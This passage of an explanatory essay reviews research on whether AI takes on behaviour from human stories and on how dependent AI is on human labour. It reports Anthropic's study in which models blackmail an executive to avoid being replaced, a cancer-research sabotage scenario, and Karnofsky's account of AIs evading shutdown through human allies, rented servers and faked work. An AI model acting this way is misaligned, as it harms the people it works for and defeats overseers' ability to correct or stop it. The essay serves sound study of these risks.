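| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned one half the time. The first and third models were fairly close to that rate, so their results are weak evidence that stories about bad AI had made them bad. The fall to 9% and 6% is much more impressive. It suggests that a small model's predictions of what an AI would do in such situations are vague, and that a fairly small amount of text can make them definite.

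The effect lasted through ordinary post-training. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can remove a behaviour more easily if the model has a clear concept of it. If so, removing every story about evil machines from the training data could be a mistake.

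A model that has read thousands of documents about AIs making the right choice may have learned only which answer people expect. The models were too weak to test as agents, and their post-training did not include rewards for solving problems, a method leading developers now use heavily. The extra documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

### The blackmail study

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what models do when someone is about to replace them. In its best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and has the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe the model and install a system with different priorities, and that he is having an affair. Anthropic ran five leading models through the scenario 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5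 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80% each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and said the models preferred ethical options when these existed. Some readers objected that the scenario was obviously a story. In a story, an affair revealed in emails just before a shutdown is there to be used, so a system that predicts text will predict that somebody uses it.

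In one version of the original study, researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. This is some evidence that the model wasn't knowingly acting out a thriller, which should have produced the opposite pattern. But it could still have been following a familiar plot without recognising it as one.

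Anthropic's own researchers later reached a similar view. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour and concluded that it mostly had not. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and very little of it covered working as an agent. They think that in the blackmail scenario the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories.

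In a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt called the AI something other than Claude, even though its goal and opportunities were the same. This is the best evidence that the model was working out which character it was playing, because a change of name would make no difference to a pure planner like Russell's coffee robot.

Stories could also improve behaviour. The researchers trained models on fiction about admirable AIs and invented documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its source. One critic pointed out that the result doesn't show that science fiction caused the problem, since models have also read plenty of stories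 in which humans blackmail one another.

Models seem to learn more from reasons than from examples of good behaviour alone. When researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI resisted temptation, its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a human with an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on a set of the scenarios with about 28 times as much text. People also learn ethics partly by giving advice, though the resemblance may be superficial.

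The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Opus 4.5's zero is better evidence of a change in character than Haiku 4.5's or Sonnet 4.5's, because Anthropic had trained those two models on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

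Whether the motive to avoid shutdown comes from stories affects the remedy more than the danger. An email agent that blackmails an executive does the company the same harm even if it got the idea from a novel. But if the motive comes from a story, developers can supply other stories, whereas an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown would return whenever a capable agent had a goal that shutdown threatened. The model's written reasoning, that shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests, fits both explanations. It matches Omohundro's argument for self-preservation and also what an AI in a film would say.

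### Less human text, more reward

All these results come from models that learned mostly from human writing, and later models may not. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI is running out of useful human text and will soon learn mainly from its own experience. An agent would act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, instead of people's opinions of its answers. One of their examples, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

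Silver and Sutton see human thought as a limit that AI should go beyond. A machine that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain the weather by spirits, and today's ideas may contain errors just as large. Silver and Sutton admit that AI may be harder to understand if it moves away from human ways of thinking. Networks that started from random numbers and saw no human games have already become better than any person at chess and Go, and any aims these networks have did not come from characters in books.

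Language models have already moved some way in this direction. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with rewards "at pretraining scale". If a developer once used 19 times as much computing for pretraining as for training with rewards, and now uses equal amounts for both, pretraining's share has fallen from 95% to 50%.

Human text's share of what the model learns may have fallen much less. A pass or fail at the end of a task conveys at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote 10,000 tokens, whereas in pretraining every token provides a correction. But rewards can reinforce the same tendency millions of times, and they act directly on the behaviour that developers sell. Models that finish a task by any means seem to have learned this more from rewards than from human text.

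Developers also use more AI-written text in training. Tice and colleagues used other models to write the roughly 11 billion tokens of extra documents in their experiment, and a language model also wrote the stories that improved Claude. Such text derives from human writing, but developers can choose what it contains. Marks and colleagues add that each new model is trained on text about its predecessors, so models may increasingly learn how an AI behaves from earlier AIs.

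Some evidence suggests that training with rewards makes models' reasoning look less human. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and without the usual human examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, performance dropped slightly. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that most wrote partly unreadable reasoning followed by clear answers. When he made models rely on only the readable parts, their accuracy fell by 53%.

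A model that words its reasoning strangely can still have ordinary aims, just as a doctor's notes can be unreadable to a patient and still be about making him well. R1-Zero also picked up some human habits without being shown them, such as saying "wait" and checking an earlier step, presumably because pretraining had made those habits available and the rewards strengthened them. But it is harder for people to check a model's aims when they can't read its reasoning.

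The evidence on behaviour so far is mildly reassuring. Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory predicted behaviour less well during 2025, even though developers greatly increased post-training that year. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and stories survived further training with rewards. But those rewards were for harmless behaviour, so the result is little evidence of what would survive a long period of rewards for winning contracts or finding security holes. Marks and colleagues expect much more post-training to give models more opportunity to develop aims that come from no human character, especially in settings that people never write about, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

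### Values, faults and manners

The claim that AI knows human values because it is trained on human data has strong support. GPT-5.4 predicted strangers' preferences better than other strangers could.

There is moderate support for the claim that models act on the values they learned from human text when the situation is familiar, because post-training can usually bring out a decent character, and more reliably when it also teaches the reasons for being decent. But good behaviour isn't the default, because human text also contains villains. Training a model on insecure code or giving it an unfamiliar job has been enough to make it act like one.

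None of these experiments supports the claim that a model would keep to human values once it had power over people. The blackmail study came closest to testing this. It gave models information they could use to blackmail a fictional executive, and most of the leading models used it. Later Claude models do not, but no one has yet tested them with leverage over people who could not switch them off.

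## How long AI will need people and what power that gives them

Today's AI models depend heavily on people, including miners, power-station crews and the technicians who replace failed servers, whereas early humans needed nothing from the other apes. Some researchers think this dependence protects humanity for now, because an AI that got rid of people would soon stop running. How much it protects people depends on how long AI needs them and whether that need gives them any power over it.

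### Why killing everyone could be suicide

Jeffrey Heninger made the protective argument for AI Impacts in 2023, in response to a passage in which Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth suddenly dropping dead. Heninger pointed out that both sides can lose a conflict. Power stations need staff, and their parts break. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the know-how is unwritten. Engineers learn it on the job from each other, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed all these people would probably doom itself.

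Heninger argues that even if an AI worked out how to do everything on its own, it couldn't be confident in its skills until it had tried them, so killing everyone first would mean gambling its future on work it had never done. Good robot hands wouldn't remove that risk, since most people have excellent hands and still couldn't run a chip factory. The AI could practise beforehand, but he thinks people would notice an AI making its own chips far more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but he expects this to be much harder than winning over a small group of its choosing, because it would need all of the relevant people, in many countries.

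The argument doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. Heninger accepts this and admits that some humans commit murder-suicide. But he notes that the usual reason for expecting an AI to kill everyone is that it has long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue.

One commenter agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but complained that Heninger had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious ways around parts of it. It isn't hard to think of some. After killing everyone, the AI wouldn't have to keep every chip running. If chips fail at random and last six years on average, the share still working after t years is

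e^(−t/6),

or about 10% after 14 years. An AI that could manage on a tenth of its chips would have about 14 years to learn to make more, and longer if it kept some switched off as spares. It would also need only about a tenth of the electricity, though it would need that from the first day.

With today's robots, an attack would still be extremely risky for an AI. But the AI wouldn't have to master every human job first, only enough of them to keep a small part of the system running while it learned the rest.

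### A population that could outlive people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a clearer threshold in January 2026. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to make constant repairs just to keep running. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

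Self-sufficiency in this sense depends on how people have deployed AI as well as on what it can do. An AI that could run a power station might still lose its electricity if people had kept that job for themselves and then suddenly died. Cotra doesn't expect people to keep such jobs for long. She thinks AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate their own work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years.

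Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debated the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

### What divides Cotra and Lee

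Cotra and Lee agree that current humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the robots' brains are the larger problem, while Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. If Cotra is right, better software could make existing robots useful almost at once, but if Lee is right, engineers first have to design better machines, and then factories have to build them in huge numbers.

Lee's favourite example is the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. This is much harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the common reply that robot hands might make up for a poor sense of touch, much as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee allowed that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines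 with bigger knobs.

He sees repairs as a separate and very large obstacle. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Repairs matter even more once no people are left to do them. Suppose that each hour of robot work causes r hours of repairs, and that other robots do the repairing. The share of robot time left for anything else is

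1 − r.

If r is 0.05, robots have 95% of their time left to work in mines and power stations. If r is 0.6, they have 40% left, and if r is 1, they spend all their time repairing one another, no matter how many robots there are.

Lee has also seen promising robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects that going from a humanoid prototype that can do what people do to 100 million or a billion affordable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

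Like Heninger, Lee emphasises tacit knowledge, which people have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks, and suggests that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it pays to automate the work, and that AI will get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

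Lee wasn't sure that automating chip factories would bring such large gains, since he suspected that machines already did most of the routine work there. Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, which puts pressure on everyone to build more factories. She is right about the pressure, since Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that strong demand led the company to add another factory in Tainan. But production there will start only in the first half of 2028, which is the kind of delay Lee means when he says physical things take longer than software.

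Lee and Cotra may disagree most about the last 1% of each job. Lee expects businesses to keep choosing specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of the work, with a person to carry the parts over or fix what breaks. The remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If AI depends on a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and other people have to climb telephone poles and get into crawl spaces to connect cables. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Her comparison assumes that developers can find similarly broad data on physical work, but the internet, which supplied the essays, has much less data on what a hand feels while connecting a cable.

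AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very intelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Robot sales would give no warning of this. Lee had suggested that living tissue may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match; engineers can build an airliner, for example, but not a bird that lands on a branch. Cotra concluded instead that AI might skip steel and plastic and use something closer to biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

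Forecasters who disagree like this tend to have a theory about why the other side is wrong. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, a summary of a 2026 interview, describes one camp as thinking that people always predict revolutions and are always wrong, and the other as thinking that people keep refusing to consider what would follow if machines could do everything. Lee's delivery robots are a fair example for the first camp, but they are weaker evidence about machines that could build and repair more machines, because nobody has seen an industry like that grow.

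### Robots in late 2026

Both Cotra and Lee said they would watch how many humanoid robots companies make. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's estimate that more than 13,000 were shipped in 2025. The market analysts Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and over 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Other counts are much higher. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports an industry leader's claim that China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of the year. Analysts evidently count different things, but they agree that the number is growing quickly.

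How long this growth lasts matters more than the current total. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Suppose a self-sufficient AI population needed 16 million new ones a year. That is about a thousand times as many, or ten doublings:

- at one doubling every six months, 5 years
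- at one doubling a year, 10 years
- at one doubling every two years, 20 years.

Cotra's forecast could still hold if the present growth rate halved. If the rate fell to a quarter of its present level, the robots would arrive at about the earliest date that Lee finds plausible. Denain and Rivière warn that the six-month pace is probably anomalous, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

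Production would also run into a shortage of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs about six of them, so current supply could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise. They assume, without predicting it, that a sudden breakthrough in what robots can do causes a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. In that case, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The research firm IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030.

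Most humanoid robots still do little of the work that AI depends on. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. By its figures, the manufacturing share was roughly 3,000 robots worldwide. Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

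Ordinary industrial robots, such as mechanical arms, are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 59% of that year's new robots. But even in South Korea, the most automated country, the IFR counts 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about eight employees per robot. Western Europe has 37 employees per robot, based on figures in the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026).

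Chip factories matter most to the argument. Samsung has set up a group to develop robots for its factories and expects to begin with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). In November, it joined two rival memory-chip makers, SK hynix and Micron, to standardise how such robots recharge, as chipmakers push towards factories without people (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). Lee had doubted that automating the remaining work in these factories would bring much benefit. The companies that own them seem to disagree, though they are still agreeing on how to charge the robots and are a long way from running the factories without engineers.

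### Needed but not in charge

Even if AI needs people for another 50 years, people may not stay in control for that long. Humans depend on wheat for food and on bees to pollinate many other crops, but that dependence doesn't give wheat or bees control over humans. The citizens of ancient Sparta lived on food grown by the helots, a subject people who greatly outnumbered them, yet ruled them by terror for centuries. Most of the helots in Messenia became free only after a Theban army invaded in about 369 BC.

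Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In the debate, Lee described a possible scenario in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Slow progress in robotics therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeover, but it would lengthen the period in which an AI that had taken control would have reason to keep people alive and working.

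In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested measuring how much an industry depends on people and on AIs by asking what would happen to its output if all the people, or all the AIs, were gone. The table applies her terms to the production of AI, which includes chips, power and everything else needed to make and run the models.

| Stage | What would happen to AI production |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | It would stop without people |
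| Adequacy | It could just about continue without people |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | It would speed up without people |

People and machines can both be close to indispensable. Cotra notes that farming without people would produce nothing, while farming without modern machinery would probably lose well over 90% of its yield. This comparison measures need rather than power. Farm workers are as necessary as anyone by this measure, yet in most countries they are among the worst paid, because employers can replace any one of them and they seldom all stop work together.

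### From need to leverage

A strike works only if enough people join it. Heninger argued that an AI would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, but it might only need them to keep going to work as usual. A quartz miner may not know which chips his quartz ends up in. To use their power against a dangerous AI, people like him would have to learn that they were supporting it, agree that it was dangerous, and give up their wages while the AI or its owners offered more money to anyone who stayed.

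People's power over AI depends heavily on how many of them it needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions now sustain the AI population, and Lee didn't dispute it. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would knowingly work for an AI that had turned against humanity, whether for money, out of fear or because they believed in it. That would be 80,000 recruits from a world of 8 billion. They would fill fewer than 0.3% of the jobs if the AI needed 30 million workers, but if it needed only 5,000, there would be 16 recruits for each job. Cotra makes the same point without these figures, arguing that a few willing defectors or coerced workers could keep an AI going once it needs only thousands or hundreds of people. They might not need rare skills if the AI knew how to do the work and could talk them through it.

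Lee doubts that the number will fall that far while the remaining tasks are so scattered. But employers already have reasons to reduce it. In June 2026, TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) described a system through which Samsung shares factory data with its suppliers to prepare for a chip factory without people. Roughly translated, the headline is that union strikes will no longer have Samsung by the throat. This is the headline writer's account of the motive, and sharing data is only an early step. But if a union couldn't shut down a chip factory, its workers also couldn't stop it from supplying a dangerous AI.

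People also have to notice the danger while refusing to cooperate would still make a difference. Heninger assumed that an AI's attempts to make its own chips would be easy to spot. That may be true of secret attempts, but companies are automating chip factories openly, so an AI could wait while people built, tested and paid for everything it needed. Cotra also expects a confusing period in which robots do much of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few workers are. People could go on believing they had a veto after they had lost it, which is one way gradual disempowerment might go unnoticed.

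Switching AI off would be less drastic than a strike across the whole supply chain, and people could do it sooner. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, explained in 2022 why he took little comfort from this. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training the first AI able to do a skilled person's remote work would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could then provide

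10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of AI work, which is about 300 million years. Its owner could run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The result depends on the ratio between the two costs. If training took only a hundredth as much computing, there would be 3 million copies, which is still a very large workforce.

Karnofsky argues that if many AIs worked together against people, they would probably find a way to avoid shutdown. They could earn money online and recruit human allies through threats, tricks or sincere promises of good treatment later. These allies could run the AIs on servers rented in their own names, so that the authorities wouldn't know which machines to switch off. Other AIs might stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs.

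He assumes that the AIs coordinate and want to overthrow humanity, so his argument addresses only what they could do. He also leaves out that 300 million copies need far more chips, electricity and maintenance than 3 million do. A larger population of AIs would be better at persuading people, but it would also depend on more people, unless it was willing to shrink.

His argument has more force when the AIs are doing work that people want. Let D be the harm a dangerous AI would do if people left it running, C the cost of switching it off, and q the chance that it really is dangerous. Switching it off is worthwhile if

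qD > C.

If D, the harm a dangerous AI would do, is 100, and C, the loss from switching it off, is 1 because AI is only a convenience, people should switch it off when the chance of danger is above 1%. When hospitals, banks and power grids all rely on it and C is 30, they should wait until the chance is above 30%. An AI could become much harder to switch off just because people had come to rely on it, even if it hid nothing and got no better at fighting. The real decision would be harder still, because a company that switched off its own AI would bear the whole loss, while everybody would share the benefit.

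People's reliance on AI appears to be growing quickly. According to a note introducing Rosenfeld in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to $45 billion about five months later. Revenue is a rough measure of reliance, since customers also pay for things they could easily do without. Many firms could still return to how they worked a year or two ago, but that gets harder once the people who knew the old way have left. For example, a hospital that has replaced its night staff with AI can't quickly hire them back.

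Software can spread through an economy in months, while a chip factory takes years to build, so people may come to depend on AI much faster than AI stops depending on them. If so, people could lose most of their leverage long before AI is self-sufficient. The dates Cotra and Lee forecast would then both be too late a deadline for getting AI's goals right.

### Counting the people behind AI

Cotra would like someone to map all of AI production, from mines and power stations to TSMC's factories, and record which tasks people do and which machines do. The map would show how many people could stop work today without affecting the AIs. She would then track how many people are still needed each year, and whether they need special skills or could just follow an AI's instructions. Until someone does this, her figure of tens of millions is only a guess. Lee's forecast would look much too slow if the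 true number fell below a million within a few years, while Cotra's would look much too fast if it stayed in the tens of millions as chip production multiplied.

Cotra also wants a graph of how robot hands are improving, and asks whether anyone could build a really good hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, Lee's doubts about hardware are right. Lee would pay most attention to humanoids, including their price and how easily people can repair them. If other kinds of robot improved rapidly but there were few humanoids, that would suggest to him that people were keeping the last 1% of the work.

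A count of workers would still not show how soon their refusal to work would affect AI. If chips last six years on average, a year without chip production would shrink AI's existing stock by only about 15%. Power-station crews could stop a data centre almost immediately, but they would also cut off homes and hospitals unless they could cut off the data centre alone. The map would be more useful if it recorded how long AI could manage without each group of workers and who else would suffer in the meantime.

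Companies could test some of this directly. A chipmaker could keep its staff out of one factory for a week and see when production stopped. A business that relies on AI could switch it off for a day, list what broke, and repeat this every year to see whether doing without it was getting harder.
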